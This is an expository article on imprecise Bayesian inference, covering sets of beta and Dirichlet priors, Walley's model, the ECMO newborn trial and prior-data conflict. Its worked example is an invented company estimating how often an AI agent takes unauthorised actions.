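# Updating sets of priors with sparse data: imprecise Bayesian models and dilation

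## Updating one prior and updating a set of priors

An imprecise Bayesian model starts with a set of prior distributions, while ordinary Bayesian inference starts with one. The analyst updates every prior in the set on the same observations and reports the range of results, usually as a lowest and a highest probability. This approach suits problems where experts disagree or know little. It makes the most difference when data are scarce, because a large enough sample brings most sensible priors to nearly the same answer. Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Peter Walley, whose book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* appeared in 1991, and the philosopher Isaac Levi, who had argued since the 1970s that a rational person's beliefs need not fit a single probability distribution.

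In this invented example, a company has watched 20 deployments of an AI agent. It wants to know p, the probability that a deployment includes an unauthorised action, such as deleting files that nobody asked the agent to touch.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, chosen before looking at the records. The likelihood is the probability of the records given each value of p. If the deployments are independent and share the same p, and if monitoring catches every unauthorised action, then k events in n deployments have a likelihood proportional to p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each value of p, then rescales the product so that the total probability is 1, which gives the posterior.

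The arithmetic is easy when the prior is a beta distribution, one of a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Textbooks usually write it with two parameters, alpha and beta. Walter, Aslett and Coolen (2016), in *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors*, prefer a prior mean y = alpha/(alpha + beta) and a prior strength n0 = alpha + beta, and for present purposes these are much the more readable pair. In this notation the prior density is proportional to p^(n0·y − 1) · (1 − p)^(n0·(1 − y) − 1). Multiplying by the likelihood just adds k to the first exponent and n − k to the second, so the posterior is again a beta distribution. Its strength is n0 + n, and its mean is

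(n0·y + k)/(n0 + n) = [n0/(n0 + n)] · y + [n/(n0 + n)] · (k/n).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency. The prior strength n0 is the weight on y, and the sample size n is the weight on k/n. A prior of strength 20 therefore counts for as much as 20 observed deployments, which is why statisticians also call n0 a pseudocount. The variance of the prior is y(1 − y)/(n0 + 1), so a larger n0 concentrates the distribution more tightly around its mean.

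Suppose the company's analyst picks y = 0.05 and n0 = 20, which amounts to one event in 20 imaginary deployments. After 0 events in the 20 real deployments, the posterior mean is 1/40, or 0.025. After 1 event it is 0.05, and after 6 events it is 0.175.

The prior has half the weight in each of these answers, because it counts as 20 imaginary deployments alongside the 20 real ones, and it always contributes 0.025 to the total. That is a seventh of the answer after 6 events, half after 1 event, and all of it after none. A manager who reads "2.5 per cent, after 20 clean deployments" is therefore reading half the analyst's prior mean, and other priors would give other answers.

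| Prior | 0 events in 20 | 1 event | 6 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0.05, n0 = 2 | 0.0045 | 0.050 | 0.277 |
| y = 0.05, n0 = 20 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.175 |
| y = 0.05, n0 = 200 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| y = 0.5, n0 = 2 (flat prior) | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.318 |
| y = 0.5, n0 = 1 (Jeffreys prior) | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.310 |

Every posterior mean in the table depends on the prior as well as the data. The first three priors share a best guess and differ only in strength, yet after 20 clean deployments their posterior means differ by a factor of ten. The last two are standard attempts at neutrality. *Bayesian Inference* (2010) describes such "noninformative" priors as designed to minimize the prior's influence on the result. These two priors' posterior means still differ by a factor of nearly two. The flat prior, which treats every value of p alike, gives exactly the same posterior mean, 0.045,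 as the prior worth 200 deployments.

### From one prior to many

If experts disagree about which row is right, averaging their distributions into one prior hides their disagreement and can also contradict a judgment they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example in which two experts agree that events X and Y are independent, but one gives each event probability 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The averaged distribution assigns 1/2 to each event and 5/18 to both together. Independence would require 1/4, so the events are no longer independent under the average.

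The alternative is to keep every prior that the analyst is willing to treat as compatible with the evidence. Levi calls this set of priors a credal set. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability that an event happens is 1 minus the lower probability that it does not.

Suppose the company's set contains every beta prior with a mean between 0.01 and 0.10 and a strength of 20 (again invented). In this model the probability of an unauthorised action in the next deployment equals the mean of p, so before any data the lower probability is 0.01 and the upper probability is 0.10.

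To learn from data, the analyst updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule and keeps all the results, a procedure Walley named the generalized Bayes rule. Walter and Coolen (2016) note in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* that Walley rigorously defended it as a requirement of coherence, which roughly means that a person's betting commitments before and after the data must be consistent. In the example, the analyst only has to apply the posterior mean formula at the two ends of the set. The lower and upper probabilities for the next deployment are 0.005 and 0.05 after 0 events, 0.03 and 0.075 after 1 event, and 0.155 and 0.20 after 6 events.

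All three intervals are 0.045 wide, half the original 0.09. Walter and Coolen show that when every prior in the set has the same strength, n0, the width after n observations is the original width multiplied by n0/(n0 + n), regardless of the number of events.

The analyst also has to choose whether the set contains only beta distributions or also mixtures of them, such as one that puts half its weight on the prior with mean 0.01 and half on the prior with mean 0.10. Including mixtures does not change the range of posterior means. An updated mixture is a mixture of the updated betas, with weight shifted toward whichever made the data more probable, so its mean stays between theirs. Including mixtures can increase the largest posterior variance, however, because a mixture of two betas with very different means can have a larger variance than either.

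Bayes' rule applies to each member of the set, and an analyst who keeps only the endpoints of the probability intervals will go wrong. In a famous example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Red has probability 1/3 in every member of the set, while black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. Suppose someone draws a ball and reports that it is not yellow. If the analyst updates each member, the probability of black still ranges from 0 to 2/3. But an analyst who has only the endpoints might divide the upper probability of black (2/3) by the lower probability of "not yellow" (1/3) and get 2, which is not a valid probability. The endpoints omit the fact that black and yellow add up to 2/3 in every member. Such facts also matter for dilation, in which the interval for an event widens whatever an observation turns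 out to be.

### Ranges that look alike

A reported range of "between 0.5 and 5 per cent" could mean several quite different things, and readers are unlikely to know which unless the analyst explains it.

An interval for p might be a credible interval. With the single prior y = 0.05, n0 = 20 and no events in 20 deployments, the 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.0006 to 0.090. This interval describes the uncertainty about p that remains for somebody who fully accepts the prior, so it does not allow for doubt about the prior itself.

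The interval from 0.005 to 0.05, which came from the set of priors, is a range of posterior means. It shows how far the estimate moves as the prior varies across the set, and it has no associated probability, such as 95 per cent, of containing p. An analyst who wants to show both kinds of uncertainty can compute a credible interval for every prior in the set and take the union, as Walter and Coolen do in one of their illustrations. For the company, the union runs from practically 0 to 0.135.

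The range of posterior means also shrinks faster than the credible interval as the sample grows. The width of a credible interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, while the range of posterior means, for a set like this one, is inversely proportional to n0 + n. At 20 deployments, the credible interval is 0.089 wide and the range of posterior means is 0.045, so disagreement over the prior matters a good deal. If the company had watched 2,000 deployments and seen 100 events, the credible interval would be about 0.019 wide and the range of posterior means less than 0.001, so the disagreement would hardly matter.

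The report might instead give the spread of the experts' best guesses. Suppose three hypothetical experts answer 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10. The spread runs from 0.01 to 0.10, as do the prior means in the company's set, but nobody can update it because a best guess doesn't include a prior strength. If the expert who answered 0.10 has a prior strength of 5, 20 clean deployments lower the estimate to 0.02. With a strength of 100, they lower it only to 0.083. The three guesses also don't mark the limits of what the experts think reasonable, since the one who answered 0.04 may consider 0.15 nearly as good. And three people who have read the same memo may agree closely even if they know very little.

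Walley tentatively suggested reading the width of a properly computed interval as a measure of how much evidence there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an interval can also be wide because the evidence conflicts, as when one witness reports that a coin favours heads and another, equally reliable, reports that it favours tails.

### What the set stands for

People have long disagreed about what a set of priors represents. On one view, each person has, or ought to have, a single prior, and the set is an incomplete description of it. This is the view of robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes an earlier, stricter formulation by Berger, in which an answer is good only if any reasonable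 prior and sampling model would have led to approximately the same one. The analyst can therefore check the range of posteriors and, if it is small, stop worrying about the exact prior.

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, worked out such ranges for a class of priors that give weight 1 − ε to a base prior and ε to some other distribution. If the base is the company's prior with y = 0.05 and n0 = 20, ε is 0.1 (an invented value), and the other distribution can be anything, the posterior mean ranges only from 0.020 to 0.027 after 0 events, but from 0.16 to 0.33 after 6. A robust Bayesian could comfortably report the first result but would go back to the experts about the second.

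Levi rejected the idea that a single prior must lie behind the set. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, borrowed a metaphor from the statistician I. J. Good and called the robust view a "black box" reading: one distribution sits in the box, and the set lists the hypotheses about which one it is. He reserved the word "imprecise" for this situation. His own view was that belief can be "indeterminate". A person may examine the evidence with perfect clarity and conclude that it does not justify picking one distribution, in which case every distribution left in the set is permissible and the set describes the belief completely. Walley thought along similar lines. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, an opponent of the view, quotes him as holding that lack of evidence is the most important reason for imprecise models. (Walley and most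 later writers use "imprecise" for both cases, which has not helped.)

The dispute affects how we judge people's choices in Ellsberg's urn problem. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3. On the black box reading, anyone who chooses this way has made a mistake, because they had a single probability for black all along, even if they could not state it. On Levi's reading, each choice is best under some permissible distribution, and a person need not use the same distribution for both choices.

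A defender of single priors can answer part of this. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of 100 tosses and another has never been tossed. A Bayesian with a single prior may assign heads a probability of 1/2 for both, but with a much larger n0 for the first coin, so a few more tosses will shift the second estimate far more. A single prior can therefore represent the amount of evidence through n0. Still, the analyst has to supply an exact n0, which is often harder to defend than the mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a difference in stability does not by itself give anyone a reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested coin, since the probability of heads on the next toss is the same for both.

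Whether a set of priors is imprecise or indeterminate also determines what further questioning of experts can achieve. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, observe that more careful elicitation can in principle shrink an imprecise set towards the single prior underlying it, but an indeterminate set has no such prior to find. New data can narrow either kind of set. A set can also be both imprecise and indeterminate, when somebody reports an indeterminate belief inaccurately. Experts who disagree after full discussion seem closer to Levi's case of indeterminacy, because each may have a definite prior but the group has none that more interviews could uncover.

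The analyst updates every member of the set and keeps all the results, whether one unknown member is the true prior or every member is permissible. In the first case, Bayes' rule gives the true prior's posterior, which must be among the updated members. In the second, each member should respond to the data as a single prior would. Levi, in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, explicitly requires every distribution permissible after the evidence to come, by ordinary conditioning, from one that was permissible before it. He also requires every earlier distribution to lead to a later one, in his simplified case where none gives the evidence probability zero.

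The readings differ earlier, when the analyst decides which priors to admit. According to Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, the robust reading requires each prior to be sensible on its own. The other reading requires only that the class as a whole be reasonable. No expert in the company's case would defend a prior with a mean of 0.999, but a near-ignorance set has to include priors at least that extreme, because its interval for the next outcome runs from 0 to 1 before any data arrive.

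## Starting from near-ignorance: the imprecise beta and Dirichlet models

Walley built the best-known near-ignorance set for an analyst who knows nothing about a process beyond the outcomes counted so far. *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (Walley, 1996) explains it with a bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and wants the probability that the next marble is red. Nobody knows in advance which colours the bag contains or how many colours there are. The proportions stay the same from draw to draw because the bag is very large or each marble is put back.

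Suppose the analyst lists some possible colours, with unknown proportions θ1, θ2 and so on that add up to 1. The usual prior for such proportions is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories. Its density is proportional to

θ1^(s·t1 − 1) · θ2^(s·t2 − 1) · …

Here t1, t2 and so on are the prior means, which also add up to 1, and s is Walley's letter for the prior strength, n0 in the notation used so far. Updating adds each colour's count to its exponent, as it did for the beta distribution. For a colour with prior mean t that appeared k times in n draws, the posterior mean is

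(k + s·t)/(n + s),

and this is also the probability that the next marble has that colour.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes s and lets the prior means take every possible value. The probability falls towards k/(n + s) as t approaches 0 and rises towards (k + s)/(n + s) as t approaches 1. These limits are the lower and upper probabilities. They are equivalent to adding s imaginary marbles to the record, all of some other colour for the lower bound and all of the colour in question for the upper bound. Before any draws, k and n are both 0, so the bounds for every colour are 0 and 1, a vacuous interval. When there are only two categories, the Dirichlet priors are beta priors and the model is called the imprecise beta model.

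After one red marble in six draws, the probability of red lies between 1/8 and 3/8 with s = 2, and between 1/7 and 2/7 with s = 1. For the company and its AI agent, with s = 2, the probability of an unauthorised action in the next deployment lies between 0 and 0.091 after no unauthorised actions in 20 deployments, and between 0.045 and 0.136 after one.

### The same marbles under other methods

A Bayesian who wants one neutral prior has to decide how many imaginary marbles to add and how to share them among the colours. The flat prior adds one marble for each listed category, and the Jeffreys prior adds half a marble. Perks's 1947 prior divides a single marble equally among the categories, and Haldane's 1948 prior adds none. Lee, who reworked Walley's examples in software, gives the resulting probabilities of red for three ways of listing the categories.

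| Prior | Four colours, one of them red | Red or not red | Three categories, two of them red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Jeffreys | 0.188 | 0.214 | 0.267 |
| Perks | 0.179 | 0.214 | 0.238 |
| Haldane | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The draws are the same in every column, and only the description of the bag changes, for instance by distinguishing light red from dark red. Under the flat prior, these changes move the answer from 0.20 to 0.33. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, points out that longer lists can push the flat and Jeffreys answers anywhere between 0 and 1. The Perks answer can move only between 1/7 and 2/7, which are Walley's bounds with s = 1. Haldane's prior gives the same answer for every list because it repeats the observed frequency, so after a single red draw it gives probability 1 to the whole bag being red.

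In 1964, Thatcher derived frequentist confidence limits, which use no prior, for the number of successes in future observations. Bernard shows that for one future marble these limits again correspond to 1/7 and 2/7. Thatcher found that no single prior could reproduce both limits. The lower limit corresponds to a prior whose one imaginary marble is not red, and the upper limit to a prior whose imaginary marble is red.

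All these intervals are for the next draw. The proportion of red marbles in the bag is still much more uncertain after six draws. With s = 2, Lee gives this proportion a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.003 to 0.659, compared with 0.013 to 0.527 under the flat prior for "red or not red".

### Why the list of categories should not matter

Walley wanted inferences that do not depend on how the analyst describes the possible outcomes, a requirement that later writers call the representation invariance principle. His model satisfies it because Dirichlet priors remain Dirichlet when categories are merged. If the analyst merges blue and green, s stays the same and the merged category's prior mean is the sum of the two old ones. Walley's set contains every combination of prior means, so merging categories produces the full set for the shorter list. The bounds for red depend only on k, n and s.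 Bernard notes in *Analysis of Local or Asymmetric Dependencies in Contingency Tables* that the invariance holds only if the analyst chooses s without regard to the number of categories.

The company could easily run into the same problem. Suppose its incident form divides unauthorised actions into four kinds. After 20 clean deployments, a flat prior over "clean" and "unauthorised" gives a probability of 1/22, or 0.045, that the next deployment includes an unauthorised action. A flat prior over "clean" and the four kinds gives 4/25, or 0.16. Splitting the category more than triples the estimated risk, even though the data are the same. Walley's interval is 0 to 0.091 with either set of categories.

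### The newborn-treatment trial

Walley also applied the model to trials of treatments for newborn babies with heart and lung failure. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes the main trial, at two Harvard hospitals. The babies had severe persistent pulmonary hypertension, which leaves too little oxygen in the blood. At these hospitals, 11 of 13 such babies had died on conventional treatment in 1982 and 1983. An alternative was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which oxygenates the blood outside the body with a simplified heart-lung machine. In the only earlier randomised trial, in Michigan, the one baby given conventional treatment died and all 11 given ECMO survived.

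Ware and his colleagues thought this was too little evidence to justify routine use. They randomised babies until four had died in one group, and gave all later babies the other treatment. When randomisation stopped, 6 of 10 babies had survived on conventional treatment and 9 of 9 on ECMO. Another 20 babies then received ECMO, and 19 survived.

Walley asked of such data which treatment is more effective and when randomisation should stop. To answer the first question, the analyst can use a separate imprecise beta model for each group. With s = 2 in each, as in Lee's reworking, the priors least favourable to ECMO add two imaginary deaths to the ECMO group and two imaginary survivors to the other. Under these priors, the probability that ECMO has the higher survival rate is 0.815. Under the priors most favourable to ECMO, it is practically 1. According to Bernard, Walley suggested s = 1 for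 each group, which raises the lower probability to 0.946. This equals 1 minus the p-value (0.054) from Fisher's exact test, the standard frequentist test for a small table like this one.

The decision to stop depends instead on the next baby's probability of survival under each treatment. In *Using imprecise probabilities to address the questions of inference and decision*, Gurrin, Sly and Burton (2002) separate the question of which treatment is better from the question of whether the next patient should decline randomisation, because a baby benefits only from the treatment it receives. With s = 2, that probability is between 0.818 and 1 on ECMO and between 0.5 and 0.667 on conventional treatment. The intervals don't overlap, so every pair of priors in the two sets gives the baby a better chance on ECMO, by between 15 and 50 percentage points.

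If non-overlapping intervals are enough to stop a trial, this one could have stopped one baby earlier. The last baby randomised was on conventional treatment. Assuming this baby was the fourth death, the intervals before it was randomised were 0.818 to 1 and 0.545 to 0.727, which already didn't overlap.

But the same test would have prevented the trial from starting. The Michigan results alone give intervals of 0.846 to 1 for ECMO and 0 to 0.667 for conventional treatment, and the second interval is based on one baby, the sickest in that study. On those results, the lower probability that ECMO has the higher survival rate is only 0.73. It seems reasonable to want more evidence. Ware's trial found a much better survival rate on conventional treatment than either the Michigan baby or the hospitals' records had suggested.

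A later British trial of 185 babies supported the choice of ECMO. Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* reports that 68 per cent survived on ECMO and 41 per cent on conventional care. The 27-point difference is within the range of 15 to 50, but both survival rates are below the intervals from the Harvard data. The British babies may have differed from the American ones, and a range of posterior means need not contain the true rate.

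### Choosing s

Raising s from 1 to 2 reduced the lower probability in the trial from 0.946 to 0.815, so the choice of s needs some justification. The simplest interpretation of s is the number of observations needed to halve the width of the interval from its initial value of 1. As s gets close to 0, the model approaches Haldane's prior and learns far too quickly, while a very large s keeps the interval close to [0, 1] whatever the data.

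Walley suggested s = 1 or s = 2. The main argument for setting s to at least 1 is that the interval then covers the answers from several rival methods. In Bernard's example, a statistician observes 8 successes in 10 trials and tests whether the true success rate is at most 1/2. The p-value ranges from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on the rule for ending the experiment and on whether the statistician counts the observed result as "more extreme". The imprecise beta model with s = 1 gives exactly this range for the probability that the rate is at most 1/2, and the usual objective Bayesian answers all fall inside it.

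One argument for s = 2 is that the flat prior for two categories has a strength of 2, so a smaller s would leave it out of the set. Bernard also found support for s = 2 when he used the model to estimate a mean from Darwin's maize measurements and compared the results with those of more common methods. Nobody has found a comparable principle that sets an upper limit on s. In his 2006 lectures, Bernard described the choice of s as unsettled, especially for problems with many categories.

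These arguments show which values of s would satisfy statisticians of different schools, but they don't use any facts about marbles, babies or AI agents. This is a fair objection to the model, which doesn't require an exact prior mean but still requires an exact prior strength. After 20 clean deployments, the company's upper bound is s/(20 + s), which is 0.048 for s = 1 and 0.091 for s = 2. To lower it to 0.01, the company would need 99 clean deployments if s = 1 and 198 if s = 2. Letting s vary between 1 and 2 doesn't help, because the interval for s = 2 contains all the others.

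### What the interval leaves out

Every prior in Walley's set has the same strength, so, as with the company's first set, the width of the interval doesn't depend on the number of events. The width starts at 1 and falls to s/(n + s) after n observations. With s = 2, the company's interval is therefore 0.091 wide after 20 deployments, whether there were 0, 1 or 6 events. Six unauthorised actions would surprise an engineer who had expected one in a hundred deployments, but the interval just moves upwards, to between 0.273 and 0.364, without widening. The set contains only weak priors, which the data quickly outweigh. By contrast, the earlier prior worth 200 deployments still gives 0.073 after 6 events, far below the model's lower bound. The next section describes how an analyst can build sets of expert priors whose intervals do widen after a surprise.

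If no event has ever occurred, k is 0 and the lower bound is 0, whether the company has watched 20 deployments or 20 million. Statisticians call this inertia. It does limited harm here, because a safety manager usually cares more about the upper bound, which falls with each clean deployment. The lower bound also rises above 0 once the first event occurs.

The width of s/(n + s) applies only to the next outcome, and the same data can leave other questions almost completely open. Bernard considers 0 events in 100 observations and asks whether the true rate exceeds 0.001. With s = 1, the probability that it does lies between 0 and 0.905. For the company, with 20 clean deployments and s = 2, the probability that p exceeds 0.05 lies between 0 and 0.72. The probability that the next 1,000 deployments are all clean lies between 0.0004 and 1, so a manager planning a large rollout learns practically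 nothing from the model. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) prove in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* that if observers might mistake any outcome for any other, however rarely, even the interval for the next outcome stays at 0 to 1 no matter how much data they collect.

In other respects, people have found the model too bold. If the first marble drawn is red, the lower probability that the next is also red is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2. Several statisticians who commented on Walley's paper thought this surprisingly high for someone who claims to know nothing about the bag. It is this high because fixing s limits how much weight any prior in the set can carry against the data. Fixing s also puts informative bounds on some probabilities before any data arrive. With two categories and s = 2, the probability that the company's first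 two deployments turn out alike, both clean or both not, is at least 2/3.

### An alternative without priors

In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin (2005) proposed a method that needs neither a prior nor a value of s. They call it nonparametric predictive inference, because it deals only with future observations. The method represents the process as a wheel with a spinning arrow, on which each colour occupies one unbroken segment of unknown size. The n past observations are lines from the centre to the rim that divide the wheel into n slices, and the next observation is equally likely to fall in any slice.

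Lines of the same colour must lie next to one another, so a slice between two red lines is certainly red. The slices just outside the red lines may or may not be red. If a colour has appeared k times and at least one other colour has appeared, between k − 1 and k + 1 slices belong to it, so its lower probability is (k − 1)/n and its upper probability is (k + 1)/n. In Walley's example, this gives 0 to 2/6 for red, which appeared once, and 2/6 to 4/6 for blue, which appeared three times.

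Coolen and Augustin's method handles new colours more sensibly than Walley's does. Suppose six draws from one bag are all blue, and six draws from another are all different colours. Most people would think a new colour more likely on the next draw from the second bag. With s = 2, Walley's model gives a new colour a probability between 0 and 0.25 in both cases. Coolen and Augustin's upper probability is 1/6 for the first bag and 1 for the second.

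Coolen and Augustin reject representation invariance. Suppose the first three marbles are yellow, blue and white, and the analyst wants the probability that the next is red or yellow. Walley's model with s = 2 gives 0.2 to 0.6 however the analyst groups the colours. Coolen and Augustin's model gives 0 to 1 if the analyst records each colour separately, but 0 to 2/3 if the analyst records only "red or yellow" and "other". They defend this by comparing a detailed record to a statistical model with many parameters, which can describe more but predicts less precisely from the same data. The comparison is reasonable, but a company could use this dependence on categories to narrow its reported interval by keeping less detailed records.

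The company's intervals under each approach are as follows.

| Method | 0 events in 20 | 1 event | 6 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walley, s = 1 | 0 to 0.048 | 0.048 to 0.095 | 0.286 to 0.333 |
| Walley, s = 2 | 0 to 0.091 | 0.045 to 0.136 | 0.273 to 0.364 |
| Coolen and Augustin | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.25 to 0.35 |

The models disagree most clearly after the first unauthorised action, which raises Walley's lower bound above 0. Coolen and Augustin's lower bound stays at 0 until there is a second. Coolen and Augustin argue that we can infer nothing definite about a category's size from one sighting without assuming something about how many categories exist, and they accept that some readers will find this too cautious. They also note that knowing the number of categories would reduce the imprecision, and the company does know that there are only two.

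Their method has fewer uses than Walley's. It gives no probability that p exceeds 0.05, for example, because p is not a future observation. It also cannot include prior judgments, which an analyst can easily add to a Dirichlet model. If the company's engineers know something about how the agent behaves, the analyst will need a set of priors that reflects it.

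## Sets of expert priors and data that contradict them

The company's engineers have watched their agent in testing and expect unauthorised actions to be rare. If 6 of the first 20 deployments include one, the reported probability should be less certain than if the data had matched their expectations. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict, which occurs when the prior made the observations very unlikely and the sample is too small to outweigh it. Walter (2013), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict*, assumes that the analyst has already dealt with outliers. Even then, it may be unclear whether to doubt the prior or the data collection.

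### How a single prior hides the conflict

Under the company's earlier prior, with a mean of 0.05 and a strength of 20, the probability of 6 or more events in 20 deployments is only about 0.012. If 6 events do occur, the posterior mean is 0.175, halfway between the prior mean and the observed frequency of 0.30. Now suppose a colleague with a prior mean of 0.15 and the same strength had seen 4 events in 20 deployments, close to the 3 the colleague expected. Both analysts would have 7 events in 40 deployments, counting the imaginary ones in their priors, so they would have the same posterior distribution, and it wouldn't show which analyst's prior had conflicted with the data.

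Walter (2010), in *"Strong happiness" and other properties of certain imprecise probability models*, gives a starker example. Two analysts have priors of strength 8. The first expects a proportion of 0.75 and observes 12 successes in 16 trials, which matches the prior exactly. The second expects 0.25 and observes 16 successes in 16 trials. Both end up with a posterior mean of 0.75, and their variances fall from 0.021 to 0.0075. The second analyst is therefore as confident as the first, even though the data strongly contradicted the second analyst's prior.

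The variance of a beta distribution does depend on the data, because it depends on the mean. The company's posterior after 6 events has a standard deviation of 0.059, compared with 0.048 for the prior. But as explained in Walter's thesis, this happens only because beta distributions have less room to spread when their means are near 0 or 1, and the variance does not systematically increase when data are surprising. With a normal prior for the mean of normal data with known variance, the posterior variance is n0/(n0 + n) times the prior variance wherever the data fall.

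### Letting the prior strength vary

Using several experts doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the engineers' prior means run from 0.02 to 0.10 and every prior has a strength of 20. Because the strength is fixed, the interval after 20 deployments is 0.04 wide however many events occur. After 6 events, a rate three times the highest prior mean, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.20, so the engineers appear to agree more than they did before seeing data that contradicted them all.

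In his 1991 book, Walley had already suggested remedying the beta case by letting the strength vary as well. Suppose the company's set contains every beta prior with a mean from 0.02 to 0.10 and a strength from 5 to 40 (also invented).

| Events in 20 deployments | Strength fixed at 20 | Strength from 5 to 40 | Width, strength 5 to 40 | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.080 | 5.0 |
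| 0 | 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.004 to 0.067 | 0.063 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 0.035 to 0.075 | 0.030 to 0.083 | 0.053 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.060 to 0.100 | 0.047 to 0.100 | 0.053 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.110 to 0.150 | 0.080 to 0.180 | 0.100 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 0.160 to 0.200 | 0.113 to 0.260 | 0.147 | 2.3 |

This set is a rectangle when plotted by strength and mean, and each bound on the posterior mean comes from one of its corners. The posterior mean always rises with the prior mean, so the lower bound comes from a prior with mean 0.02 and the upper bound from one with mean 0.10. The strength that gives each bound depends on the data, because the data move a strong prior less than a weak one.

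After 1 event, the observed frequency is 0.05, which lies between the two prior means. Both bounds on the posterior mean therefore use a strength of 40, which moves the prior means toward 0.05 as little as possible. The lower bound comes from the prior with mean 0.02 and is (0.8 + 1)/60, or 0.030. The upper bound comes from the prior with mean 0.10 and is (4 + 1)/60, or 0.083.

With no events, the observed frequency is below both prior means. The upper bound still comes from a prior of strength 40, but the lower bound now comes from the weakest prior (mean 0.02, strength 5), which moves furthest towards 0 and gives 0.1/25, or 0.004. After 6 events, the frequency of 0.30 is above both means. The lower bound then comes from the prior with mean 0.02 and strength 40, which gives 6.8/60, or 0.113, and the upper bound comes from the prior with mean 0.10 and strength 5, which gives 6.5/25, or 0.260.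 The two bounds come from priors of different strengths only when the frequency falls outside the experts' range, and this difference in strength widens the interval.

Walter's thesis gives a formula for the width. If L and H are the lowest and highest strengths, and d is the distance from the observed frequency to the nearest prior mean in the set, the width after n observations is

H · (range of prior means)/(H + n) + d · n(H − L)/[(L + n)(H + n)].

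The first term is the width for a fixed strength of H. The second is the extra width due to conflict, which is zero if the frequency lies inside the range. For the company after 20 deployments, the width is 0.053 + 0.467d. With 6 events, d is 0.20, so the conflict adds 0.093.

For a given d, this extra width is largest when n equals the square root of L times H, which is about 14 for the company. It is smaller for much smaller samples because they barely move the priors, and for much larger ones because the data outweigh the priors. If 30 per cent of deployments continued to include an unauthorised action, the interval after 200 deployments would run from 0.253 to 0.295.

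The wider interval is still fairly narrow. After 6 events in 20 deployments, its upper end is 0.26, below the observed frequency of 0.30, because even the weakest prior counts as 5 imaginary deployments with at most half an event in total. An engineer who thought the experts were wrong would find no support for 0.30 in the report.

### Wider on which scale?

After 6 events, the company's interval widens from 0.08 to 0.147, but the ratio of its upper end to its lower end falls from 5 to 2.3. If no events occur, the width falls to 0.063 and the ratio rises to about 17. In both cases, whether the experts' answers have moved apart depends on whether we compare them by subtracting or dividing.

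The contrast gets more extreme as clean deployments accumulate. With no events, the posterior mean is the number of imaginary events divided by n0 + n. The weakest, most optimistic prior contributes 0.1 imaginary events and the strongest, most pessimistic one contributes 4. These numbers stay fixed as n grows, so the ratio of the bounds approaches 40 while the width approaches 0. After 1,000 clean deployments, the bounds are about 0.0001 and 0.0038. A manager planning 100 more deployments can ignore the difference, but one planning a million should expect anywhere between 100 and 3,800 unauthorised actions.

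The absolute width is the natural measure when the loss from an error is proportional to the probability and the number of deployments is modest. The ratio of the ends is more informative for comparing how many times safer one system is than another, but it depends on which outcome the company counts. After 20 clean deployments, the probability of a clean deployment lies between 0.933 and 0.996, and those ends differ by a factor of only 1.07. The ratio of the odds is the same whichever outcome the company counts. It is 5.4 before any data, 17.8 after no events and 2.7 after 6 events. A statement that an interval "widened" should therefore specify the scale. From here on, "wider" means a larger difference between the ends.

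### Other kinds of data

*Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* (Walter and Augustin, 2009) extended this approach beyond counts of events to the exponential family, which includes many common distributions, such as the binomial, normal, Poisson and exponential. For these distributions, an analyst can summarise a sample by the average of some quantity and choose a type of prior that Bayes' rule updates in a simple way. The weighted-average formula for beta priors then applies, with the sample average in place of the observed frequency.

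Quaeghebeur and de Cooman had already built sets of such priors with a fixed strength in 2005. Walter and Augustin showed that these sets are insensitive to conflict between the prior and the data, for the same reason as the company's first set, and proposed using a range of strengths instead. The same corners then give the bounds, and the same formula gives the width.

Walter's thesis has an example of estimating a normal mean from 10 observations with a known variance of 1, using prior means from 3 to 4. With a prior strength of 5, a sample average of 4 gives posterior means from 3.67 to 4, and a sample average of 8 gives 6.33 to 6.67. Both intervals are a third of a unit wide, even though 8 is far outside the experts' range of prior means. If the prior strength instead varies from 1 to 25, the intervals become 3.29 to 4 and 4.43 to 7.64. The second is then more than four times as wide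 as the first and more than three times as wide as the experts' range.

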